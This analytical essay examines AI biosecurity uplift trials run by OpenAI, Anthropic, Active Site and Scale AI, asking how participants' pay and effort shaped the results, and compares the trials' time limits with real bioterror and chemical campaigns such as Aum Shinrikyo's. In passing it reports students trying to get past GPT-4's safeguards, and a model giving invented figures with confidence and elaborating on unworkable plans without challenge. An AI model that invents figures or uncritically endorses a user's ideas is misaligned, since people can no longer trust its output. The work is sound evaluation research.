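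But participants may also have settled for answers that were good enough. On four of the five tasks, very few scored 9 or 10 for accuracy, so most had room to improve. OpenAI observed that people who search the internet don't always write down every relevant detail, even when they have found it and think it important. This lack of effort in writing up probably helps to explain why answers written with GPT-4 were longer and scored higher on completeness (by 0.82 points for biologists and 0.41 for students, again not significantly). Scores for innovation were low throughout, and OpenAI suggested that participants had relied on familiar techniques because those were enough to complete the exercise.

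Knowing how participants were paid would help to decide between these explanations. If OpenAI paid a flat fee, someone who left after three hours instead of five raised their hourly rate by about two-thirds, so leaving early is weak evidence that they thought the work was done. If it paid by the hour, the same person gave up two hours' wages, which people are less likely to do while they can still see something to fix. OpenAI listed participants' pay among the costs that make such studies expensive, but its account does not give the amount or mention any bonus for good answers.

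"Good enough" seems the better description. The participants had finished in that they had answered every question, but someone who intended to act on the answers would probably have used the spare time to check them. OpenAI's account mentions no reason for participants to do so.

The timings give no sign that this apparent lack of effort differed between the arms. Participants with GPT-4 took about as long as those without it and rated the tasks about as difficult. They visited fewer web pages per question, possibly because they were making less effort or because the model had already given them what they needed. Some participants with access never used the model, and others used nothing else. OpenAI chose not to correct for this, reasoning that real users also make such choices, but an attacker with months to spare might try both the model and other sources.

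We can't learn much about effort by comparing biologists with students, because the two groups had different versions of GPT-4. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the biologists', and some students spent much of their time trying to get past the model's safeguards. The biologists' larger gain could reflect their expertise, the more compliant model or both.

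OpenAI listed several possible reasons why its results looked more positive for AI than RAND's, including its study's much shorter duration. If a chatbot mainly saves people reading time, it should help more in a three-hour session than over seven weeks. But the two studies also differed in their models, tasks and scoring, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of time.

### Contractors and employees at Anthropic

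Anthropic's trials used newer models with their safeguards removed, which avoids the frustration that RAND's cells described. In February 2025, Anthropic reported trials in which contractors and its own employees had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. In May 2025, it reported a similar trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with contractors only. The marks are percentages on Deloitte's rubric.

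| Model | Participants | Time allowed | Score without model | Score with model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Contractors | 12 hours over two days | 24% | 50% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic employees | 12 hours over two days | 27% | 57% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Contractors | Up to two days | 25% | 42% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Contractors | Up to two days | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |

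Anthropic describes these studies as controlled trials but does not report how many hours participants worked or what it paid the contractors. It does not mention a bonus. Participants had up to two days, but they may not have used both.

The first two rows come closest to a comparison of groups with different motivations. Employees of an AI company have a stake in knowing what its model can do, and colleagues may see how they performed. They scored 3 points higher than the contractors when neither group had the model and 7 points higher when both did, but the ratio of scores with the model to scores without it was the same for both groups. If employees did try harder, the extra effort barely changed the measured uplift.

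The employees' higher scores may not mean that they tried harder than the contractors. People weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and employees presumably had more practice with Claude, which could explain the difference without any difference in effort. Scores in the arms with the model also varied by about 20 points either way, so a 7-point gap between the groups means little. And perhaps neither group tried very hard, in which case the comparison doesn't show how someone who did would perform.

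One employee with the model scored 91%, against an average of 57%. If a committed attacker would resemble the best participants more than the typical ones, the average understates the threat, and the highest score matters at least as much. Anthropic doesn't say whether this person was unusually diligent, unusually skilled or lucky. It reports that nobody, with or without the model, produced a convincing plan free of critical failures, so even the 91% plan would have failed.

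Effort in the internet-only arm matters especially because Anthropic set its thresholds as ratios. Its analysis indicated that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable, while uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times. If the internet-only participants had tried slightly less hard and averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same plans from the model arm would have put Opus 4 above 2.8. If they had worked harder and averaged 35%, the ratio would have been 1.8, close to the result for the weaker Sonnet 4. A difference of a few points is well within the spread Anthropic gives for that arm's scores, 13 points either way.

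The trial could not have reached the upper threshold, a ratio of 5, however dangerous the model was. Scores cannot exceed 100% and the internet-only arm averaged 25%, so the ratio could not exceed 4. Reaching 5 would have required the internet-only participants to average 20% or less.

Marking also affected the uplift ratio. After Deloitte updated its rubric, the uplift for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53, although the participants' effort hadn't changed. Anthropic judged Opus 4's result close enough to a dangerous level that it could not rule out the need for stronger protections, and released the model with them. That was a sensible way to use the ratio, since it could easily have been above or below 2.8.

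The gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is easier to interpret than either model's gap over the internet. Both groups had a chatbot, so neither had cause to feel cheated, and both worked under the same time limit. The 21-point difference is therefore less likely to come from morale. (Anthropic tested an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4, so the difference may not carry over exactly to the released models.)

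In a footnote to *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic attributes the difference between its results and RAND's to better models. That is probably the main reason, since the gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 shows that a stronger model can matter a lot even when participants and time are similar. But RAND's models refused many questions, and its internet-only cells had weeks to do their own research. Both would have reduced the measured uplift even with a better model.

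In these documents, Anthropic mentions persistence but not the participants' motivation. It calls written trials much weaker stand-ins for reality because a real attack also requires hands-on skill, materials and "persistence of the actor". Anthropic seems to mean that someone might write a good plan in two days and then lack the stamina to carry it out, which would make the trial overstate the danger. A lack of persistence could also make the trial understate the danger, because a contractor may stop improving a plan long before a committed attacker would, but Anthropic's caveat does not address this.

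### Longer trials with biologists in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic had switched to participants with doctorates. To test Claude Mythos Preview, it asked biologists without a weapons background to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure within 16 hours. Graders counted critical failures, errors that would each ruin the procedure, out of a possible 18. The twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the ten with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet.

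Anthropic also had the model attempt the task by itself five times, with a wider set of tools. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures and scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the people who had used the same model. On average, then, 16 hours of a trained biologist's work added little or nothing to what the model could produce alone, and a participant could have matched or beaten the typical result by letting the model do everything.

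Low effort is one explanation, since people who accepted the model's text with light edits would score about as well as the model did. Participants may instead have worked hard but been unable to spot the model's mistakes, or the wider set of tools may have given the unaided runs an advantage. Whatever the reason, a determined person could have got more from the model than participants did in the human trial, by starting with the model's unaided output and spending the 16 hours looking for errors in it.

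An earlier group of ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, one fewer than the group using its successor, Opus 4.6. Both groups had 16 hours, but the earlier group could spread them over four days instead of three, and Anthropic warned that such differences in conditions may have affected the results. The extra day to rest or think might have helped, but with ten people in each group, a few more able or motivated participants could easily account for a difference of one failure.

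In a separate trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. No plan both relied heavily on the model and was likely to succeed. Graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Someone who needed the plan to work would have more reason to seek a second opinion than a participant who only wanted to complete the exercise. Anthropic describes no internet-only arm for this trial, so readers can't tell how well these participants would have done, or how hard they would have tried, without the model.

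Checking the model's output was also a problem in the Claude Mythos 5 trials with chemists and three-person biology teams. Chemists and expert testers told Anthropic that the model gave figures with equal confidence whether it had found, estimated or invented them, and that they could tell which only by reworking the figures independently. They also caught arithmetic errors, so at least some of them were checking carefully. Biology testers had to push the model repeatedly before it revised or withdrew over-optimistic plans. Checking figures and challenging plans are tedious, and a paid participant can skip both with no consequence beyond a lower mark. Participants who work harder might therefore benefit more from a good model.

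The biology teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan proved to have critical gaps. All five teams chose the same broad class of weapon. That may have been the sensible choice, or they may all have accepted an early suggestion from the same model without exploring further. Anthropic does not report how the teams divided their time, which might have helped distinguish between these explanations.

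A harmless exercise for the same model suggests how much a short time limit can affect the internet-only arm's results. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops against a disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, though no team did the work that way. If the estimate is roughly right, an internet-only group that stops after two days on a comparable task has barely begun, and its score is weak evidence of what a patient attacker could do in six months with the same resources.

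### What nobody published about pay

Few other developers' trials are available to compare with these. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute reviewed seven leading AI companies and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, evidently not counting OpenAI's study of GPT-4. The published accounts of the planning trials described here give no pay rate and mention no reward for a better plan, but the organisers of the Active Site laboratory trial disclosed that they paid participants by the hour, with a completion bonus.

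Anthropic mentions incentives in its account of Mythos 5, but for a different kind of task, designing genetic sequences on a computer. It compared the model with people who had done this task, and kept certain scoring measures because they had determined how those people were "incentivized and evaluated". It did not say what the incentive was.

Even a well-documented trial is hard to interpret if readers don't know the pay terms, and pay is not the only incentive. Contractors may also want more work from the firm, which gives them some reason to impress the client even without a bonus. In a planning exercise, the client sees only the document, so a contractor might reasonably spend the last few hours making the plan longer and tidier instead of checking whether it would work.

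## How hard did paid participants work in laboratory and benchmark trials?

Laboratory trials give a clearer record of success than planning exercises do, because a contractor might win over judges by padding a weak plan, but a participant can't disguise a dead cell culture that way. The organisers of the Active Site trial also kept a much better record of effort. They logged attendance, prompts and searches, and asked participants how hard they were working. Most participants attended nearly every day for eight weeks, but most failed at the hardest tasks.

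### What Active Site paid for

The recruitment advert suggests that the trial's completion bonus rewarded staying to the end rather than succeeding at the tasks. Active Site, then called Panoplia Labs, posted the advert in 2025 under the title *Hands-On Biology Wet Lab Assistant Study*. It offered $333.33 for a 20-hour week and a $1,000 "completion bonus", for a total of $5,000. Twelve weeks of wages come to $4,000, so the advertised total included the bonus, as if anyone who stayed would receive it. If the bonus had depended on completing the core laboratory tasks, only 9 of the 153 participants would have earned it.

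Panoplia Laboratories also used different wording when it did pay for success. Its *Molecular Biology Technician* offered $30 an hour for a six-week gene-building project in early 2026, plus a $1,000 bonus "contingent on successful completion of the tasks".

Participants in the 2025 trial may not have received exactly the advertised amounts, because the advert was for twelve weeks from 2 June and the trial ran for eight weeks from 26 June. Eight weeks of wages at the advertised rate come to about $2,667, so an unchanged bonus would have made up a little over a quarter of the total.

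On these terms the wage alone was $16.67 an hour, and the bonus was mainly a reason not to leave. Someone with one week to go stood to collect $1,333 for 20 more hours, or about $67 an hour, whether or not their experiments worked. Good attendance is therefore weaker evidence of motivation than it would be without the bonus. Duke University Health System's *Compensation and Payments to Research Participants and Research Personnel* (2025) ordinarily discourages completion bonuses and directs its board to check that the amount is not large enough to keep people in a study they would otherwise have left. A different board, Advarra, approved the Active Site trial.

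### How hard people worked during the eight weeks

Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, and 128 of the 153 attended at least 35. A session counted only if the participant stayed for at least 3 hours and 36 minutes of the scheduled four hours. The advert listed a grade average above 3.5, which would have favoured people who were used to working hard. However, grades do not appear among the trial's published eligibility criteria.

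The organisers used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, to find out what people did with those hours. Participants filled it in daily for each task they reported working on.

| Average self-rating | Internet only, week 1 | Internet only, week 8 | With models, week 1 | With models, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Frustration | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

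The arms differed in reported effort by 0.3 points in week 8, a gap that could easily be due to chance because individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points. This is mildly reassuring about whether one arm tried harder than the other. Over the same weeks, people in the internet-only arm became more convinced that a model would have helped them, a belief that might lead them to resent their assignment and give up. They still reported at least as much effort as the people who had the models, who had become less confident that the models were useful.

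The ratings are weaker evidence of whether both arms were trying hard enough. In the questionnaire's usual wording, participants rate how hard they had to work to reach their level of performance, so someone with modest aims can truthfully report working hard. Nobody has a committed attacker's score to compare with the participants' ratings. The week 8 averages also exclude people who had left the trial by then.

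Computer logs show that participants in the model arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, about one every ten minutes. Over the whole trial, individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Two people withdrew within 48 hours without using the models.

About 40% of the model arm had no recorded image uploads. They may have missed an opportunity, since many laboratory problems are easier to photograph than to describe. However, the true share who never uploaded an image may be lower, because the organisers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models. Anyone who sent images only to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all tokens, would be recorded as having sent none.

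Neither using the models more heavily nor uploading more images clearly predicted success at growing cells (the odds ratio for images was 0.95, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 1.52). These results don't show that effort made no difference, because the number of prompts is a poor measure of effort. People ask more questions when they are stuck and fewer when their cells are thriving, so a diligent participant and a struggling one could have identical logs.

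Looking harder for information may have helped. The organisers recorded YouTube searches in both arms, and participants who searched more were more likely to grow cells successfully (odds ratio 1.45 per standard deviation), though the interval from 0.96 to 2.18 just includes no effect. The clearest predictor of success was ability, as measured by a test of nonverbal reasoning (odds ratio 1.91, with an interval from 1.24 to 3 or slightly less), rather than any measure of activity.

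### Why so few people finished

Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models seriously hindering participants or more than doubling their success rate.

The planners had expected far more people to finish. They had also estimated a success rate for each task, which helps to show where the trial went wrong. (The actual rates for DNA assembly and virus production below follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.)

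| Task | Internet only, planned | Internet only, actual | With models, planned | With models, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Participants met or beat expectations on growing cells, a task that needs regular attention over weeks. If they had been coasting, they should have fallen short there too. They did fall short on the other two tasks, but the planners had probably been too optimistic about those. So had subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), who expected 12% of the internet-only arm and 27% of the model arm to finish.

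Low motivation could still have contributed to the failures on the harder tasks. Participants chose which tasks to work on, and someone paid by the hour lost no pay by staying with a familiar one. An attacker who needed all three steps could not avoid the harder ones. Hong and colleagues found that people with models were more likely to start the tasks. The models may have told them how to begin, or made beginning less daunting.

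Participants were also short of time, which good attendance couldn't fix because it doesn't make cells grow faster. They had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt the virus task, and in the internet-only arm it took until day 45 of the roughly 53-day trial for half of them to do so. Many therefore had about a week or less for a task they had never tried.

The rules allowed unlimited attempts, but some attempts took much longer than others. Participants who succeeded at measuring small volumes of liquid needed a median of eight attempts in the internet-only arm and five in the model arm. For DNA assembly and virus production, the median was two in both arms. Most successes on these harder tasks therefore came within the first few attempts. This is consistent with participants giving up too soon, but also with a schedule that left no time for a fifth or sixth attempt.

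Another obstacle was that the models often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. A more determined person might have checked the advice more carefully, although a novice may not know which part to doubt.

A determined person would also have studied between sessions, which the trial banned. The ban mattered most for DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right pieces and materials, which someone can work on at home. Two hours of reading after each of the 39 sessions would have added 78 hours, or 50% more time than the trial allowed. The organisers also blocked email and messaging, so participants couldn't ask a friend who knew the technique.

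### Does hourly pay explain the result?

The obvious criticism of such trials is that hourly pay does not reproduce an attacker's motivation. If so, the low success rates reflect the wages as much as the models.

The Active Site data support only part of this criticism. Participants paid by the hour did not stay away, report little effort or neglect their cells. Hourly pay also cannot explain why the models gave wrong advice or why the virus task had to wait for the cells. But participants earned money for attendance and apparently not for success, so the criticism remains plausible where harder work was optional, such as starting an unfamiliar task, checking a model's answer against another source or repeating a failed procedure.

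The participants had motives besides money. The advert promised a certificate, and half of the participants came from biological subjects, so many probably wanted laboratory experience for its own sake. That may explain some of their diligence, but it would not necessarily make them care about finishing the whole sequence, since a student can learn a useful technique without completing the project.

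Cost probably did not rule out a success bonus. Nine people finished the core tasks, so even $10,000 each would have come to $90,000, under 5% of the $1.9 million that METR gives as the cost of the trial. But a bonus could have changed behaviour only within the 156 permitted hours, unless the organisers had also relaxed the ban on home study. It might have encouraged people to start the hard tasks earlier and check more of the models' answers, but it could not have given most of the internet-only arm another month to produce a virus.

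### Could weak effort explain the larger gap in the Scale AI study?

Effort should affect scores more directly in the study that Scale AI ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, because participants solved problems on a computer and didn't have to wait for cells to grow. Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups. The first was ten people, most of them from the humanities and social sciences, who worked through many written problems over two months for $28 an hour. They alternated between having access to models and having only the internet. The second was 47 people with technical backgrounds, who earned $50 an hour for programming and design tasks and typically did one task each under one condition.

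Most of the people who worked on the written problems were in-person staff with no performance incentives. Zhang and colleagues argue that these participants therefore had little reason to cheat by using AI when they weren't supposed to. That is fair, but the lack of incentives also gave them little financial reason to find the right answer.

Participants could end a task if they decided they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint, half an hour earlier. The published time limits, 90 minutes for most of the written sets and 13 hours for the longest design task, therefore show only how long people could work. Hourly staff lost no pay by giving up, because they earned the same rate on the next problem. But programmers hired for a single task lost $50 an hour if they stopped early, so they had more reason to carry on, or at least to keep the timer running.

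A rule that lets participants stop when stuck probably affects the internet-only condition more, since people without models get stuck more often. An attacker who had made no progress for half an hour would presumably try something else. Zhang and colleagues describe no exclusions for low effort and write that the study relied on participants' "honest effort".

Alternating the conditions was a sensible way to deal with differences between people, because someone who is lazy every day lowers the scores in both conditions. But it doesn't correct for people who work less hard on the days without AI, and these participants knew what help they were going without. After each task without models, the organisers asked them which obstacles they thought a model might have helped them overcome, which was a reasonable research question but probably didn't help morale.

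The main result is sensitive to any such drop in effort because people without models were right only about 5% of the time. If better motivation had raised that to 10% without changing the results of people with models, the odds ratio would have fallen from 4.16 to about 2, and the difference from 12 percentage points to 7.

It is doubtful that extra effort alone could have produced even that improvement. On two of the tests, Zhang and colleagues compared the novices with experts who also worked without AI:

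| Test | Novices, internet only | Experts, no AI | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 22.2% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 31.0% | 41.3% |

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had up to 90. If the novices' problem had been mainly a lack of effort, the extra time should have brought their scores somewhat closer to the experts'. Even if perfect motivation had raised novices without models to the experts' level, novices with models would still have led them by 6 points on the first test, down from about 23, and by 10 on the second, down from 31. This check is less reassuring for a third test, on molecular biology, where experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%.

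The longest task also suggests that people without models could work productively. Both groups received the published paper on which the task was based. Those without models scored 58% and those with them scored 53%, a difference that chance could explain. Lack of effort cannot have severely held back the people without models if they kept up with the model users on a task of up to 13 hours. However, they belonged to the better-paid technical group, so we can infer little from their effort about how hard the staff who answered the written questions worked.

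Notes from two participants also suggest that they were trying. One person without AI watched an entire video course to understand an algorithm, and another wrote that the available sources were far too complex to follow. Taken together, the evidence suggests that weak effort by participants without models may have widened the gap, but that most of it came from novices being unable to find or understand what they needed.

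In the model arm, less effort seems, unexpectedly, to have gone with better scores. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49%, almost twice the score of novices who had models to help them. A participant who pasted each question into that model and copied the answer could therefore have done much better with much less work, provided they knew which model to choose. About 83% of people with models tried to verify the output at least once, but Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. On questions like these, a lazy participant may show more uplift than a conscientious one. Copying the answer is not enough in a laboratory, where someone still has to carry out the procedure and notice when it fails.

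### Salaried employees and larger bonuses

Participants in the Los Alamos pilot were salaried employees who attempted a procedure with *E. coli* over several days, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. As with Anthropic's employees, their reputation among colleagues may have motivated them, but their salaries presumably did not depend on whether the bacteria grew. Hong and colleagues group the pilot with the few earlier hands-on studies, which were very small, short or both. A study on that scale can't show whether employees try harder than students.

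Active Site offered more generous terms in 2026. In *Summer Humanities Fellow*, it sought humanities graduates so that it could observe how people with little biology teach themselves laboratory techniques. The project closely resembled the 2025 trial, with four hours of work each weekday from late June to late August and a limit of two weeks' previous laboratory experience. Active Site offered $26.25 an hour, with possible bonuses of $230 to $2,400. Wages for the eight weeks come to about $4,200, so the largest bonus would raise a participant's pay by more than half. The wide range suggests people could earn different amounts for different achievements, though part of the bonus might reward attendance.

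Active Site's *Molecular Biology Associate*, for a project running this autumn, offers $30 an hour and a $2,000 "performance bonus" for work that includes designing and assembling DNA, the kind of task most participants failed at in 2025. The bonus adds 21% to the wages for the 16-week version and 28% for the 12-week version.

A higher success rate in these projects would not by itself show that the bonuses worked, because the models are also a year newer, the hourly pay is higher and the recruits are different. The most useful comparison would be between people without AI in each year, if Active Site gives them the same tasks. Newer models could not cause an improvement in that group, so the possible causes would be the pay, the recruits and any changes to the rules.

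## How long do real attackers keep at it?

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 with the nerve agent sarin. Its leaders had started trying to make biological and chemical weapons five years earlier, and most of their attempts had failed. The cult's persistence is better documented than any other group's because Danzig, Sageman and colleagues drew on key insiders' accounts for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). Danzig and colleagues warn that their informants sometimes forgot things or got them wrong, and the head of the biological programme refused to talk to them, so some of the dates and totals below are approximate.

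### Five years at Aum Shinrikyo

The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, told his followers to obtain botulinum toxin after his party's humiliating defeat in the February 1990 election. They released their product 20 to 40 times in and around Tokyo between March and July. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. In October, police who were still unaware of the weapons arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and removed every trace of its chemical and biological work.

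The biological programme then stopped for at least a year. Danzig and colleagues date the restart to 1992 in their timeline but to 1993 in their conclusions. Former members could not name any event that prompted it. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, said everything the cult did depended on Asahara's mood.

This time, the cult worked on anthrax. Its sprayer broke down repeatedly, neighbours complained about the smell and the police came to ask questions. The cult moved the work to the countryside and trucked the material back to Tokyo, probably for another 10 to 20 releases in July and August 1993. These failed too. The cult made smaller attempts with botulinum in late 1993, in 1994 and again five days before the subway attack.

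Sarin took less time. A senior member asked one of the cult's chemists to look into chemical weapons in June 1993, and the chemist made a small amount of sarin about a month later. The first three attacks, in November and December 1993 and May 1994, failed. The first had no effect on the rival religious leader the cult wanted to kill. During the second, the attackers' truck caught fire and one of them needed an antidote to survive. The fourth attack, in Matsumoto in June 1994, killed eight people but missed the judges the cult was targeting. By then a year had passed since the sarin work began, and more than four years since Asahara first ordered a weapon of this kind.

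In January 1995, after Japanese media reported traces of sarin near its main site, the cult began destroying its stock, which took until the end of February. In mid-March, it learned a raid was imminent, and within two days it made a new batch from material Nakagawa had hidden and attacked the subway. Danzig and colleagues believe the attack would have killed more people if the cult had still had its purer stock. Arrests and the police investigation then ended the programme, although remaining members made a few more attempts that spring.

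At the launch of the first edition, Danzig said, "It's striking that they kept coming back to this," according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news item from CNAS, the think tank that published the study.

### Persistent but careless

Aum's members persisted far longer than any paid participant could in a trial of a few days or weeks, but they did not necessarily put more effort into each hour. A conscientious undergraduate in a laboratory trial may well take more care. Aum mass-produced both biological agents without confirming that either worked, set impossible targets, and rushed attacks because Asahara wanted them quickly.

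Much of their persistence was useless because they were careless. If the material was harmless, as it almost certainly was, the fortieth release was no more likely to work than the first. Nakagawa made a similar point when he wrote that the releases of 1990 could be counted as 20 to 40 attacks, as one series of attacks, or, because the liquid contained no working toxin, as no attack at all.

Aum could not easily learn from its failures because nobody could tell what had gone wrong. The head of the biological programme blamed the sprayers, while others blamed the bacteria. According to CNAS, leaders also exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please Asahara. Aum could have kept repeating the same mistake for years, and a good adviser, human or AI, might have helped it more than another year of trying.

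The leaders also got bored. Danzig and colleagues compare them to children who tire of a toy when it becomes difficult and pick up the next one. The leaders bought land in Australia, mainly to look for uranium, and spent eight days there in September 1993. They failed to get visas for a second visit and sold the land about a year later. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, also describes short attention spans and little patience with technical problems, but says repeated failure did not dissuade the cult. Bleek worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, so his account is not fully independent. The leaders abandoned particular projects quickly but kept returning to the general aim.

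They also quarrelled, and their rivalry kept the failing biological programme going and made the more successful chemical programme less effective. The November 1993 attack on the rival leader used botulinum alongside sarin, apparently because the head of the biological programme wanted a share of the credit. In April 1994, the chemist who had first made the sarin objected to a new method that he thought was worse, but he got a severe scolding and had to use it anyway.

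Some of this persistence was not voluntary. The cult strangled a member who wanted to leave. Later, when Nakagawa became depressed after helping to murder a lawyer and his family, Asahara had him locked in a tiny cell for a month with recorded sermons playing day and night. Even so, one of the cult's killers ran off with $1.5 million around the time of the 1990 election, and many ordinary members left after campaigning brought them back into contact with the outside world. Participants in an uplift study are free to leave, so their dropout rate is a poor guide to how many members a violent organisation would lose. It may be a better guide to whether a lone attacker would give up, since no organisation can stop a lone attacker from quitting.

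### Two shorter campaigns

The followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in rural Oregon, kept up their attacks for weeks rather than years. In September and October 1984, they contaminated restaurant salad bars in the town of The Dalles and made 751 people ill. They were rehearsing for the county election in November, when they hoped to keep other voters at home. The rehearsal worked, unlike Aum's early attacks, but they never carried out the main plan. They had also brought in homeless people as extra voters, a scheme that ran into trouble with state officials. The poisoning came to light a year later because the leaders fell out and Rajneesh publicly accused his former deputy.

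How long a group persists may depend as much on its goal as on the strength of its motivation. The Rajneeshees had a political aim with a fixed date, so they had little reason to continue once the election looked lost. Aum wanted to bring about the end of the world and had no such deadline.

The anthrax letters of 2001 went out in two batches about three weeks apart, the first to news organisations and the second to two US senators. The Department of Justice said when it closed the case that the letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. Its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, had acted alone in sending them. He had died in 2008 without standing trial.

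The three weeks between the mailings are not a measure of how long the attack took to prepare. The Department of Justice released a chart of the hours that Ivins spent in his laboratory at night, but an outsider can't easily tell whether such hours went to ordinary work or to preparing a crime. Organisers of an uplift study can record what participants do with their time. An insider may also need very little extra time because years of legitimate work have already taught them most of what they need. No letters followed the second batch, although nobody had been arrested. The sender may have lost interest, become frightened or achieved what they wanted.

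### The attackers' time and the participants' time

| Case or study | Time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Aum, biological weapons | 5 years, with a break of at least a year | Arrests after the subway attack |
| Aum, sarin | 12 months to the first deaths, 21 to the subway attack | Arrests after the subway attack |
| Rajneeshees | About 2 months | They dropped the election plan |
| Anthrax letters | 3 weeks between mailings, preparation time unknown | Unknown |
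| RAND planning exercise | Up to 80 hours per person over 7 weeks | Time limit |
| OpenAI written tasks | Up to 5 hours | Most participants stopped after about 3 |
| Anthropic written trials with a stated limit | 12 to 16 hours | Time limit |
| Active Site laboratory trial | Up to 156 hours over 8 weeks | End of the schedule |
| Scale AI computer tasks | Mostly 90 minutes, up to 13 hours | Time limit, or lack of progress |

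The rows are not directly comparable, because the attackers' figures are in calendar time and most of the participants' figures are in working hours. Aum's leaders were also running a religion, the chemist was making drugs and other substances as well as sarin, and Nakagawa was looking after Asahara's health. The large-scale releases of biological agents took up only about nine months of the five years. Nobody recorded how many hours anyone worked.

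Even so, the gap is large. The 156 hours at Active Site amount to about four weeks of full-time work. Someone who worked on sarin half-time for the year before the Matsumoto attack would have put in about 1,000 hours, more than six times as many. Aum also had many more people, with about 100 members helping to build and run its sarin factory, although it never worked as planned. Participants in the shorter planning studies had less time than Aum's leaders spent on their uranium trip to Australia.

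The Rajneeshees' campaign lasted about as long as the Active Site trial, so real attackers do not always outlast studies. But the Rajneeshees chose something much easier than the tasks in that trial. As a rule of thumb, Danzig and colleagues suggest that a bomb-maker needs days, a chemist weeks, a biologist months and a nuclear terrorist years. An attacker willing to work for six weeks could finish some of these projects but would have to abandon others, which is one reason an impatient attacker might choose an easier weapon.

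By August 1993, after repeated failures with biological agents, Asahara was giving priority to chemical weapons, which were easier. If access to AI had made the biological work go better, Aum might have stuck with it. Frustrated attackers can switch weapons instead of trying harder or giving up. An uplift study that gives participants no easier alternative to their task can't detect whether AI makes switching less likely.

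### The attackers nobody hears about

Aum's five years are striking partly because groups like it are rare. *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, a teaching text on non-proliferation, describes a steep drop at each stage, with few terrorists considering biological agents, fewer making a serious effort to develop them, and fewer still trying to use them. It counts six commonly cited incidents. Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, Aum's and the anthrax letters. Most people who consider such an attack probably give up long before a typical uplift study would end.

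Most people who give up early are missing from the record, because someone who reads about a weapon for a weekend and loses interest leaves little for investigators to find. A group that buys equipment and poisons its neighbours leaves much more evidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 groups consider an attack, 90 drop the idea within a month and 10 persist for more than a year. If the authorities find out about 3 of the 90 and 5 of the 10, then 5 of the 8 known groups (63%) are persistent, compared with 10% of all the groups.

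Wider surveys only partly solve this problem. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) collected cases of illicit use of biological agents since 1900, including allegations that never led to a conviction, and tried to separate these from proven cases. Including allegations should capture more plots that stopped early, but it also brings in rumours and still misses people who were never accused.

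Known cases exaggerate how persistent the average would-be attacker is, but they may also understate how long the most persistent would continue if left alone. Police ended Aum's programme after five years, so we don't know how long its leaders would have kept going. Nakagawa believed that the cult would have managed mass production within a few more years. Fear of the police did not make the leaders give up their aim, as far as Danzig and colleagues could tell, but it repeatedly made them destroy equipment, move or attack before they were ready.

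People call attackers "committed" in hindsight. In the summer of 1990, after months of ineffective spraying, an observer might reasonably have expected Aum's leaders to give up.

### What should a study try to reproduce?

A study of the many people who might briefly attempt an attack does not need unusually motivated participants. A few weeks of part-time work, with freedom to give up, would be closer to these people's behaviour than a schedule that pays participants to stay, and large completion bonuses could make the study less realistic. Organisers should treat the time at which each participant gives up as an outcome, because a chatbot that keeps dabblers going for an extra month could turn some of them into serious attackers.

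Studies simulating organised groups that seek mass casualties should aim for several months of work, with time to fail at the hardest step, find out why and try again. Aum took a year to get from its first interest in sarin to a deadly attack, and its biological programme still had nothing usable after five years. An eight-week laboratory trial covers the beginning of such an effort. A two-day planning exercise covers less, and its organisers shouldn't claim that the result shows what a committed group could achieve.

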